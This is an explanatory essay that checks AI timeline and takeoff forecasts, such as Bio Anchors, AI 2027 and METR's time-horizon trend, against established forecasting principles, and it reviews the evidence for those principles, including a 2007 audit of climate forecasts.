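# How AI timeline and takeoff forecasts measure up to established forecasting principles

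## What do the main AI forecasts claim, and what does an audit check?

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability and how fast it will improve after that. They use surveys of researchers, trends in computing power and test scores, simulations and judgment, and policymakers and companies plan around the results. Older research has tested which forecasting methods reduce error in fields such as economics, politics and business. In 2015, J. Scott Armstrong, Kesten Green and Andreas Graefe turned much of that research into the Golden Rule checklist, 28 guidelines for keeping a forecast consistent with what people already know. One way to audit AI forecasts is to check them against guidelines like these. The audit has to start with what each forecaster predicted, because forecasters rarely predict the same thing.

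### AGI, timelines and takeoff

Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach this or another stated level. A takeoff forecast estimates how fast AI will improve once it does much of the research that improves AI.

The same evidence can change a person's timeline forecast more than their takeoff forecast. In late 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took this as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold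 it back.

The forecast date for AGI can move by decades depending on how AGI is defined. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of published AI researchers about two milestones that most people would call AGI. The researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

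Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, separate three stages that a loosely worded question runs together:

- Capability: a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it.
- Deployment: widely used products and workplaces include it.
- Social transformation: its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable on a large scale.

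The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

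The stages don't explain the 69-year gap. Sarma and colleagues interpret the 2116 date as including deployment, but the question of when occupations become *automatable* is about capability. Some of the gap probably comes from how the survey questions were worded. Definitions also get changed when surveys are cited. In one chapter, Sarma and colleagues describe the 2023 survey using a much lower bar, AI that can do most professions as well as a typical human. That definition comes from an older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016).

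### The forecasts

Two of the best-known forecasts start from computation. In Bio Anchors (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using biological comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs. Cotra then projected when developers would be able to afford that much "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computation. Davidson's takeoff model (2023) kept this calculation and added a feedback loop, in which AI takes over some research tasks, research speeds up, and AI becomes able to do more of the tasks. The AI Futures Project gives the original median of Davidson's model as 2040, while Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 2043.

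METR's extrapolation starts from measured ability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half. So h, the model's 50% time horizon, is the time a person takes to do a task that the model has an even chance of completing. It measures task difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that it is not the length of time a model can work alone.

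From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days, or seven months, and reached about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. Reaching a working month, or 167 hours, would take roughly six and a half more doublings. At the same pace, that would take a little under four years, until around the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031. When METR (2026) repeated the measurement with a larger set of tasks, the long-run doubling time was 196.5 days, compared with 195.8 days for the old set.

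AI 2027 (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario supported by forecasting models. One extended the time-horizon trend and added the speed-up from AI doing AI research. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced these models with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The project avoids the term AGI where it can and forecasts dates for narrower milestones. A *superhuman coder* gives a company the output it would get from 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. A *superhuman AI researcher* can do all of AI research and makes the human researchers obsolete. The most recent dates are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

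Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues for short timelines. Sarma and colleagues group it with the view that current designs, given more computation and help from AI-assisted research, will be enough for AGI.

The remaining forecasts are collections of other people's judgments. They come from the researcher surveys, Metaculus and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Metaculus is a website that pools the predictions of hundreds of forecasters, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports its AGI dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI dates.

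In the table, a median is the year that a forecaster thinks is as likely to be too late as too early.

| Forecast | Author and year | Method | Headline claim when published | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Ajeya Cotra, 2020 | Computation needed, set against computation affordable | Transformative AI: median about 2050 | 2040 (Cotra's own median, 2022) |
| Takeoff model | Tom Davidson, 2023 | Bio Anchors plus AI's contribution to AI research | AGI in the early 2040s; a few years from slight to full automation of AI research | Earlier, with no new date; accelerating takeoff more likely (November 2026) |
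| Situational Awareness | Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Argument from continued scaling | AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s | — |
| AI 2027 | Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Scenario with supporting models | Superhuman coder: model medians 2027 to 2028 | See the next row |
| AI Futures Model | AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Time-horizon trend plus simulated automation of research | Superhuman coder: about 2032 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (November 2026) |
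| Time-horizon extrapolation | Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | Exponential trend in task length | Month-long software tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031 | Long-run doubling time almost unchanged (January 2026) |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Katja Grace and colleagues, 2022 and 2023 | Questionnaire | Machines better at every task: median 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| Metaculus | Site's forecasters, since 2020 | Pooled individual forecasts | AGI: median about 50 years away (2020) | 2033 (February 2026) |
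| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Repeated survey of a fixed panel | AGI, if it comes before 2100: median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | — |

The dates in the last two columns refer to different events. The AI Futures Project's milestones happen inside a single AI company, possibly before anyone outside knows. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists instead forecast the year when most of them would agree that AGI exists as a commercial product. The institute defines that product as one that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus has a four-part definition that includes robotics. Cotra's target was AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, which sounds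 like Sarma and colleagues' third stage, but the calculation gives the year when someone could afford to train such a system.

Forecasters also keep revising their dates, so an audit has to specify which version of a forecast it is checking. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked the published medians of 15 forecasters and groups. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several then moved them later during 2025, and every individual who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

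### How to read a probability forecast

A probability forecast assigns chances to different outcomes instead of predicting a single one. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 hours and her 80th percentile about 40 hours. This means she saw a one-in-five chance of a result below about 15 hours and the same chance of one above about 40. The range from 15 to 40 hours is called a 60% interval because it leaves out 20% at each end. A wide interval expresses uncertainty, and a result near its edge should not be very surprising.

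Intervals for AGI tend to be lopsided. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10th percentile of mid-2027 for the full automation of coding, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The early end lies five years before the median and the late end more than fifty years after it. (The model, run with Lifland's own inputs, had a median of late 2030. Lifland pushed it back to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data, so even "Lifland's forecast" can mean two different things.)

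The same lopsidedness makes the mean a poor summary. Across all the groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed, the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, while the mean was 2081. Respondents couldn't name a year in the past but could go as late as the year 5000, and a few very late answers raise a mean considerably.

Some medians are conditional, and dropping the condition changes the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. These experts therefore gave AGI roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050. Without the condition, the year by which they gave it a 50% chance falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

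Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events and about seventy happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If AGI arrives in 2027, that doesn't refute someone who gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, although someone who said 60% would deserve more credit.

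### Two kinds of check

AGI is a single event that hasn't happened yet by the definitions in the table. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. There are still two ways to check the forecasts, each suited to a different question.

An audit of procedure checks whether the forecasters used sound methods, such as disclosing their assumptions and testing how far the answer depends on a single guess. Anyone can do this before the forecast event happens, and the findings are useful whatever the outcome. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes a small audit of this kind. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's alternative. One of the 33, which governs whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could by itself move the date for full coding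 automation from 2028 to 2049.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes shows whether the forecasters were right. For now, this is possible only for smaller questions that have already resolved, such as those about test scores and company revenues. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* scores a survey about 2025 this way. The respondents' combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

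Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions may be weak evidence of how accurate their AGI timelines are. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because much of their disagreement is about what high scores will lead to.

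Even the arrival of AGI would not show which forecasting methods were good. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil both based their dates on the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Also in 1999, Kurzweil predicted 2029. If AGI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will be scored as right and Moravec as wrong twice, even though they used much the same method with different inputs. Someone would have to examine how Kurzweil chose his inputs to find out whether he had better reasons for them or better luck.

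Checking a forecast's procedure can't replace scoring its accuracy either. A forecaster can disclose everything, reason carefully and still be wrong by decades because of one bad input, and an auditor who doesn't know the right value of that input may not notice the error. Sarma and colleagues therefore call for adversarial testing of the influential models' core assumptions now, and systematic comparison of the models' predictions with events as the evidence comes in.

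## What do the forecasting principles say, and how strong is the evidence for them?

*Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) estimates that a forecaster who ignores a typical guideline in its checklist can expect 44% more error. That figure is an average over guidelines with very unequal evidence. A few are supported by ten or more papers, many by one, and seven by none.

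### Two meanings of "conservative"

In its short form, the Golden Rule is "be conservative". Armstrong and colleagues started with the narrow meaning of "conservative", predicting less change when uncertain, but dropped it because it led to contradictions. Suppose a poor country has just removed many of its barriers to trade and investment. Economists have reason to expect faster growth there, so a forecaster who lowers the growth forecast out of caution ignores that knowledge. Or suppose a company with a small share of the baked-bean market cuts its price by 20%. Forecasting unchanged sales would be conservative in the narrow sense, but it would ignore how past price cuts affected sales of similar products.

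For their Golden Rule, Armstrong and colleagues redefined a conservative forecast as one that is consistent with cumulative knowledge about the situation and about forecasting methods. A forecast of very large change can therefore be conservative. They describe a forecast that Moore's law will weaken as unconservative, unless there is strong evidence that its causes have changed.

The new, broader definition removes the contradictions but makes the rule harder to apply. One forecaster might expect AI progress to slow because most trends eventually do, while another expects it to speed up because AI is taking over AI research. The slowdown forecast is the conservative one under the narrow definition, but applying the broader definition requires first deciding whose evidence is better, which is what the two forecasters disagree about.

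### The checklist

Armstrong and colleagues deduced 28 guidelines from the broad definition and then searched for papers that had tested them. The guidelines fall into six groups:

- Problem formulation (six guidelines): use methods that researchers have validated in similar situations, break the problem into parts, hide the purpose of the forecast from the forecasters, test several hypotheses and methods, get signed ethics statements, and disclose data and methods in full.
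- Judgment (six): avoid unaided judgment, try different question wordings, have judges write down reasons against their forecasts, and combine independent forecasts. Two of the six are named techniques. In *judgmental bootstrapping*, a forecaster fits a model to an expert's past judgments and uses the model in the expert's place. In *structured analogies*, experts list similar past cases and rate how similar they are, and an administrator derives the forecast from how those cases turned out.
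- Extrapolation (ten): use the longest valid data series, separate the forces that push it up from those that push it down, rein in trends and seasonal patterns under certain conditions, and combine several extrapolations.
- Causal models (four): choose variables from prior knowledge, shrink uncertain effects, include every important variable, and combine dissimilar models.
- Combining (one): average the forecasts from different methods.
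- Adjustment (one): don't alter a model's forecast by unstructured judgment.

Some of these principles are hard to follow when forecasting AI. The best-known AI forecasters chose the question themselves, often because they were worried about the answer, so nobody can hide the purpose of the forecast from them.

### Where the 44% comes from

For each guideline, Armstrong and colleagues looked for evidence of how much following it reduced error compared with a less conservative approach. The average reduction was 31%. Following a guideline therefore leaves 69% of the error on average, so ignoring it increases error by about 45% (1/0.69 ≈ 1.45). They give 44% because the unrounded reduction is slightly below 31%.

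Armstrong and colleagues used a geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios of remaining error and takes a root, so large reductions raise it more than they would an ordinary mean. The ordinary mean of the same figures is 28%. The median is 20%, which means that ignoring the guideline increases error by 25%. When they group the results by type of method and weight them by the number of papers, the increase is about a third.

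Their search found 105 papers with experimental comparisons, excluding those on judgmental adjustments, and they count 102 of them as supporting the checklist. That count includes papers in which the conservative procedure merely did no harm. Only about two-thirds of the papers gave enough information to calculate an effect size.

The table shows the guidelines that matter most for AI forecasts.

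| Guideline | Papers found | Papers giving an effect size | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the problem into parts | 17 | 9 | 35% |
| Test several hypotheses and methods | 0 | 0 | — |
| Disclose data and methods in full | 1 | 0 | — |
| Avoid unaided judgment | 2 | 1 | 45% |
| Have judges write reasons against their forecasts | 2 | 1 | 8% |
| Use structured analogies | 3 | 3 | 57% |
| Combine independent forecasts from judges | 18 | 10 | 15% |
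| Use the longest valid data series | 0 | 0 | — |
| Modify the trend if the series is variable or unstable | 8 | 8 | 12% |
| Modify the trend if it conflicts with known causes | 1 | 1 | 31% |
| Modify the trend if the forecast reaches further than the data | 1 | 1 | 43% |
| Modify the trend if short- and long-term directions differ | 0 | 0 | — |
| Include all important variables | 5 | 4 | 45% |
| Combine dissimilar causal models | 5 | 5 | 22% |
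| Combine different methods | 15 | 14 | 15% |
| Avoid unstructured adjustments | 4 | 1 | 64% |

Of the checklist's 28 guidelines, 20 have an effect size, and ten of those effect sizes come from only one paper each. One paper provides evidence on full disclosure but gives no effect size. The other seven have no evidence, and Armstrong and colleagues defend them as logical consequences of the rule.

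The guidelines with the least evidence tend to have the most impressive numbers. By the same geometric average, the ten with a single paper reduce error by 35%, and the ten with more than one paper reduce it by 26%. The most heavily tested guidelines, on combining, come in at 15%. This is what one would expect if some of the large effects are partly luck, since another paper would probably have pulled them down. (A single paper can still contain many tests. The 31% for trends that conflict with known causes comes from ten comparisons on five sets of data.)

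The evidence is also less independent than the number of papers suggests. In at least six of the ten single-paper cases, Armstrong, Green or Graefe wrote or co-wrote the paper. The same is true of all four papers behind the 45% figure for including every important variable, three of which are about American presidential elections. The results may still be right, but replications by other people would strengthen the evidence more than further papers from the same group.

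### What the tests compared

AI forecasters often adjust a model's output. Lifland, for example, moved the AI Futures Model's median for automated coding back by more than a year. The 64% for avoiding unstructured adjustments is weaker evidence against this than it looks, because it measures the benefit of having to give a reason for an adjustment, not the benefit of making none. It comes from an experiment by Paul Goodwin in which 48 people reviewed statistical sales forecasts and were all allowed to adjust them. Those without instructions changed 85% of the forecasts and had a median error of 10%. Those who had to pick a reason from a list changed 35% and had a median error of 3.6%. Both groups did slightly worse than the original statistical forecasts, by 2.8%.

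Other studies of adjustment have mixed results. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies and found that staff adjusted far too often. But in a review that Armstrong and colleagues cite, adjustments helped in six of eight studies where the people making them knew the field, and in only one of seven where they didn't. Lifland knows the field and published the reasons for the change, so the evidence gives little reason to object to it.

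AI forecasts use six years of measurements to predict ten or twenty years ahead, but the 43% for forecasts that reach further than the data comes from a study of newly launched medicines. The researchers had 13 weeks of sales for each product and forecast its first year. Their forecasts were more accurate when they used the average growth of similar products than when they used a standard marketing model. This supports borrowing from similar cases, but it doesn't test the guideline's other recommendation, which is to shrink the trend as the forecast reaches further ahead.

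Structured analogies have the largest effect of any guideline with more than one paper. In one of the three papers, two teams that remembered similar software projects had 82% less error in forecasting costs than five teams that didn't, but that is a very small sample. Armstrong and Green's follow-up review from about 2018, *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, used a partly different set of three studies and put the average lower, at about 40%. It also lowered the figure for shrinking trends from 12% in the original checklist to almost 5%. Both changes come from the choice of studies and how they were averaged, so the percentages in the table are rough.

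The main experiments on writing down reasons against a forecast asked people to answer general-knowledge questions and judge how likely their answers were to be right. The evidence for full disclosure is a correlation of 0.51 between how fully election pollsters reported the weaknesses of their methods and how accurate their polls were. This may be because more careful pollsters both report weaknesses more fully and run more accurate polls.

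Most of the tests used business and economic data, such as product sales, air passenger numbers and monthly economic series, and most of the rest were on elections. The forecasts usually reached from one month to a year and a half ahead, though a few went further, such as six-year forecasts of annual series and ten-year forecasts of county populations in North Carolina. Armstrong and colleagues describe no tests of forecasts about when a new technology would arrive, yet they conclude that the guidelines improve accuracy for any subject and time horizon, which goes well beyond what was tested.

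### The no-change benchmark

A forecast's error means little until there is something to compare it with. The usual comparison is with a no-change forecast, which assumes that things stay as they are. Armstrong and Fred Collopy turned this into a measure in 1992, the relative absolute error (RAE):

RAE = |forecast − outcome| / |no-change forecast − outcome|

Suppose the best AI model scores 40% on a test today, a forecaster predicts 60% for next year, and the result is 70%. The forecaster was off by 10 points and a no-change forecast would have been off by 30, so the relative absolute error (RAE) is 10/30, or about 0.33. An RAE above 1 means the forecaster would have done better by predicting no change.

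Many forecasters don't beat the no-change forecast. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) describes a comparison on 15 weekly economic indicators, in which the no-change forecast was more accurate on average than six more elaborate methods and had half the error of the most complex one. Nobody has reliably beaten the no-change forecast at predicting stock prices a day ahead.

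For most measures of AI ability, though, a no-change forecast is far too easy to beat. METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a no-change forecast is too low by a factor of more than three after one year, and almost anyone who predicts growth will have an RAE below 1. Green and Armstrong mention a second version of the benchmark, "no change from the long-term trend", which is a much fairer test. A forecaster who uses a complicated model should be able to beat someone who just extends the old doubling time.

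Neither version helps much with a one-off event. A forecast of "no AGI this year" has been correct every year so far and would stay correct until the year AGI arrived.

### Simplicity and the M competitions

Green and Armstrong also reviewed the evidence on whether complex methods forecast better than simple ones. They count a forecasting process as simple, however many variables it has, if the forecast's users can understand the method, how the model represents existing knowledge, how its parts fit together, and how the forecast bears on the decision. By this definition, the AI Futures Model would be complex if policymakers who rely on it couldn't explain how it gets from its inputs to a date, but not merely because it has 33 parameters.

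Simple forecasting methods were more accurate than complex ones, or about as accurate, in 81 of 97 comparisons from 32 papers. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, complex methods had 27% more error on average. The increase was similar for every type of method, from 24% for ways of combining forecasts to 28% for judgment, although almost two-thirds of the comparisons were of extrapolations.

In the review's favour, Green and Armstrong looked especially for cases where complexity helped, and they repeatedly asked other researchers for examples. They also call their estimates crude, because the studies defined simplicity in different ways. The estimates depend heavily on how Green and Armstrong sorted methods into simple and complex.

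They treat averaging forecasts as simple, for example, but Brighton and Gigerenzer, in the same journal issue, don't. They also count "rule-based forecasting" as simple in one comparison, although it uses 99 rules to handle up to 28 features of a data series.

Much of the evidence comes from the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run since the early 1980s. Competitors forecast the same large collection of data series, and the organisers compare the forecasts with data they held back. Green and Armstrong calculate that simple methods had 34% less error than complex ones in the first competition (1982), 27% less in the second (1993) and only about 1% less in the third (2000). They suggest that competitors had learned from the earlier results and stopped entering the complex methods that failed badly. The complex methods may also have improved.

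Neural networks did poorly for a long time. In a later contest on up to 111 monthly series, the typical neural network was 4% less accurate than a no-change forecast. In their follow-up review, Armstrong and Green called neural networks, data mining and multiple regression "unsuited for forecasting".

The next two competitions went against that conclusion. M4, in 2018, had 100,000 series. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won with a hybrid of a neural network and exponential smoothing, a simple method that averages past data and gives recent data more weight. The hybrid had nearly 10% less error than the organisers' benchmark, an average of three simple methods. All six entries that used machine learning alone did worse than that benchmark. In M5, in 2020, competitors forecast 28 days of Walmart sales across 42,840 series. Nearly all the leading teams used machine learning, mostly large sets of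 decision trees, and the winner had about 22% less error than the best simple benchmark.

The advice to prefer simple methods no longer holds in general, though M5 supports parts of it. The winning method was an equally weighted average of several models, and more than 90% of the teams failed to beat the best simple benchmark. Machine learning methods in M5 could also learn from thousands of related series, while someone extrapolating METR's time horizons has only one short series. With so little data, most of a complex model's structure has to come from the modeler's assumptions, and the M competitions don't test how well that works.

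### Tetlock's studies of expert judgment

The surveys of AI researchers collect mostly unaided judgment, which the checklist warns against. The best-known evidence on such judgment is psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about 20 years, Tetlock gathered some 27,000 political and economic forecasts from 284 experts. The experts typically gave the probabilities that something would stay the same, increase, or decrease.

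The experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. Style of thinking mattered more than specialization. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves ("foxes") did better than those who explained everything with one big theory ("hedgehogs"), and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field.

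Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In the Good Judgment Project, which began in 2011 as part of a tournament funded by American intelligence agencies, thousands of volunteers forecast world events. About an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by roughly 10%. The top 2% each year, whom Tetlock and colleagues called superforecasters, mostly stayed accurate the following year, so their success wasn't just luck.

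But these questions usually resolved within a year. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of the experts in the earlier study fell toward chance about five years out. A 2023 paper by Tetlock and colleagues, one of the few tests over longer periods, scored forecasts up to 25 years ahead. It found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

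For AI timelines, this is a reason not to give too much weight to the median forecast of either AI researchers or superforecasters. AI researchers know the subject, but most have had no practice or feedback in forecasting. Superforecasters have a good record, but not on questions like this one. The results on nuclear weapons and borders suggest that expertise helps with some long-range questions, but nobody knows yet whether the timing of AGI is one of them.

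### The critics and the reply

The journal that published the checklist also published four commentaries on it. In *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) broadly accepted the advice but thought it was true only of the average situation, and they gave two counterexamples.

In the first, Fildes and Petropoulos used 998 monthly series from the third M competition to compare several standard methods with a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. They used a relative error like the RAE. Simple exponential smoothing, which they thought could well count as conservative, scored 1.06, slightly worse than no change. ARIMA, a more flexible statistical method, scored 0.98. The gap was much larger on series where the ranking of methods stayed stable over time, with exponential smoothing at 1.37 and ARIMA at 0.93. They concluded that forecasters should look at the data before choosing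 a method. In a companion study, *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series* (2015), they found that picking a method for each series works best when the methods' relative performance is stable.

Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, replied that the same results favoured the Golden Rule. The best method overall, at 0.94, was a *damped trend*, which flattens a trend as the forecast reaches further ahead. They said it satisfied most of the relevant guidelines, whereas Fildes and Petropoulos had classified it as only partly conservative. Both sides accepted the numbers but disagreed about which methods the rule recommends. This is a weakness in the rule, because if people can decide that a method was conservative after seeing how well it did, almost no result can count against the rule.

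For uncertain causal models, Armstrong and colleagues recommend shrinking the estimated effects, or in the extreme case weighting every variable equally. In the second counterexample, Fildes and Petropoulos tested equal weights on monthly American petrol prices, using four explanatory variables. With two years of data, equal weights did about as well as ordinary regression for forecasts up to six months ahead. With nine years of data, equal weights had 14% more error than regression. Green and colleagues said it was reasonable to count this evidence, and noted that doing so would change the tally from 102 papers in favour and 3 against to 102 in favour and 4 against.

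The petrol result suggests that equal weights are useful when data is scarce, because they keep forecasters from reading too much into it, but that they waste information when there is plenty. AI forecasters mostly have little data.

Gardner (2015), *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, is a more surprising critique, since Everette Gardner helped invent the damped trend. Gardner agreed with damping variable or unstable series but doubted the other three guidelines on trends. One requires forecasters to notice changes in the underlying causes as they happen. Another, on forecasts that reach further than the data, seemed too cautious to Gardner, whose own work is forecasting how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem. Mergers and rule changes there often leave little relevant history, even when there are strong reasons to expect growth. The third guideline pulls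 short-term trends back toward the long-term trend, but Gardner pointed out that every lasting change looks like a short-term departure at first. Forecasters face the same problem when judging whether a recent speed-up in AI progress will last.

Gardner didn't think forecasters should trust accelerating trends, though. The commentary quotes Steven Schnaars, who reviewed 30 years of published forecasts about new technologies, products and markets, and warned that forecasts based on accelerating growth had the largest errors. His review covers subjects closer to AI than most of the evidence for the checklist does, but a review of past forecasts is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison of methods.

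In *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?* (2015), Paul Goodwin argued that a single "golden rule" and the word "conservative" could mislead people. He also asked how far the guidelines apply to probabilities and ranges rather than single numbers. Green and colleagues kept the word "conservative" but agreed that someone should study the question. It matters more for AI than the wording does, because the important AI forecasts are probability distributions over dates. A guideline that brings a forecast's median closer to the truth could still leave the range around it much too narrow.

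Soyer and Hogarth (2015) raised the problem of highly improbable events, which can have dire consequences when forecasters miss them. Green and colleagues answered that forecasters can reduce this risk by including every factor known to be important, even those that have varied too little in the past for a statistical model to detect their effects. They criticized forecasters who set the guidelines aside because "this situation is different", and called such claims antiscientific. Their original paper was milder, recommending that forecasters ask for evidence that things have changed and, if necessary, run experiments or study similar cases.

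The milder version is reasonable to ask of AI forecasters. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development can point to measurements of how much it already helps researchers, and others can check them. But the checklist needs evidence too. Its first guideline is to use only methods validated under similar conditions, and nobody has yet validated any method for predicting when AGI will arrive.

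## Does checking a forecast's methods reveal whether it will be accurate?

In 2007, eight years before the Golden Rule checklist, two of its authors audited the world's most influential climate forecasts and rejected them. Those forecasts have since been much more accurate than the no-change forecast the auditors preferred.

### The climate audit

In *Global Warming*, Green and Armstrong (2007) assessed the chapter that evaluates climate models in the then-latest report of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They started from 140 forecasting principles, most of them from a handbook that Armstrong had edited. After reading the chapter, each author spent about an hour rating it with software that both had helped develop, on a scale from -2 (the procedure fails the principle) to +2 (it follows the principle). Their average ratings were -1.37 and -1.35. They then discussed their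 differences and settled on final ratings.

They judged 127 principles relevant but found enough information to rate only 89. By their count the chapter violated 72 of these, 60 of them clearly. They concluded that claims of warming had "no more credence than saying that it will get colder", and that a no-change forecast would probably be more accurate.

The close agreement between the two raters is weak evidence that the ratings were right, because both had long advocated the principles. They invited others to repeat the audit, but nobody had done so by the time they published.

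The count of 72 also gives every principle the same weight, so failing to describe the decisions a forecast might affect counts as much as failing to test the method on new data. The 38 principles they couldn't rate included matching the model to the underlying phenomena, using theory to set the direction and size of effects, and including all important variables. A model built on physics should do best on these principles, so the score left out many of the climate models' strengths.

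In *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007), the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt replied that the auditors had also misunderstood how modellers test their work. Green and Armstrong had marked the models down for not being tested on data that hadn't been used to develop them. But modellers tune their models mainly to the present-day climate, not to the history of temperature changes. They had tested the models on the last ice age and had forecast the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in advance. Schmidt's post is mostly mockery, but this point is serious. An auditor who knows forecasting but not the subject can fail to recognise the tests that modellers have done.

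### How the projections turned out

Armstrong also challenged Al Gore, the former American vice president, to a ten-year bet. Armstrong would forecast no long-term trend, and Gore could choose any climate model's forecasts. Gore declined, but Armstrong kept score anyway, using warming of 3°C per century as Gore's side of the bet. Armstrong reported in *A Friendly Bet on Global Warming* that the no-change forecast had been closer in 40 of the first 60 months. It had still been closer in more months by the end of 2017, though it had lost the last two years, according to Fox News' *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet, academic says*.

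The scoring favoured Armstrong. In *Don't climate bet against the house* (2021), Schmidt pointed out that the IPCC's projections were closer to 2°C per century, and that a month-by-month count is very noisy. A forecast of 3°C per century projects only 0.03°C of warming after one year, so any month then that was less than 0.015°C above the starting level counted as a win for the no-change forecast. Monthly temperatures vary by far more than that, so the early results were close to chance. By 2020, the satellite record that Armstrong used showed warming since 2007 of more than 3°C per century, faster than the forecast that no change had supposedly beaten, so a few years of results can mislead as badly as an audit can.

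Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, used much longer periods. They compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four were too hot and three were too cool. They also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than a no-change forecast. All 17 scored above 0, and the average was 0.69, so a typical projection had a bit less than a third of the no-change forecast's error.

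A temperature projection can fail because the model gets the climate wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 projected about 54% too much warming, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). To separate the two kinds of error, Hausfather and colleagues also compared how much warming the models and the real world produced for a given amount of extra trapped heat, and found that 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Adjusting for emissions this way is the right way to test the physics, but anyone planning around Hansen's scenario in 1988 had only the unadjusted projection.

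The evaluation has some weaknesses. Schmidt is one of its four authors, so climate modellers were partly judging their own field's work, although they published all their data and code. The 17 projections aren't independent, since three are scenarios from a single Hansen model. Some of the 1970s models also benefited from errors that cancelled out. Leaving out the time it takes to warm the deep ocean made them too sensitive, while leaving out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide lowered their projected warming.

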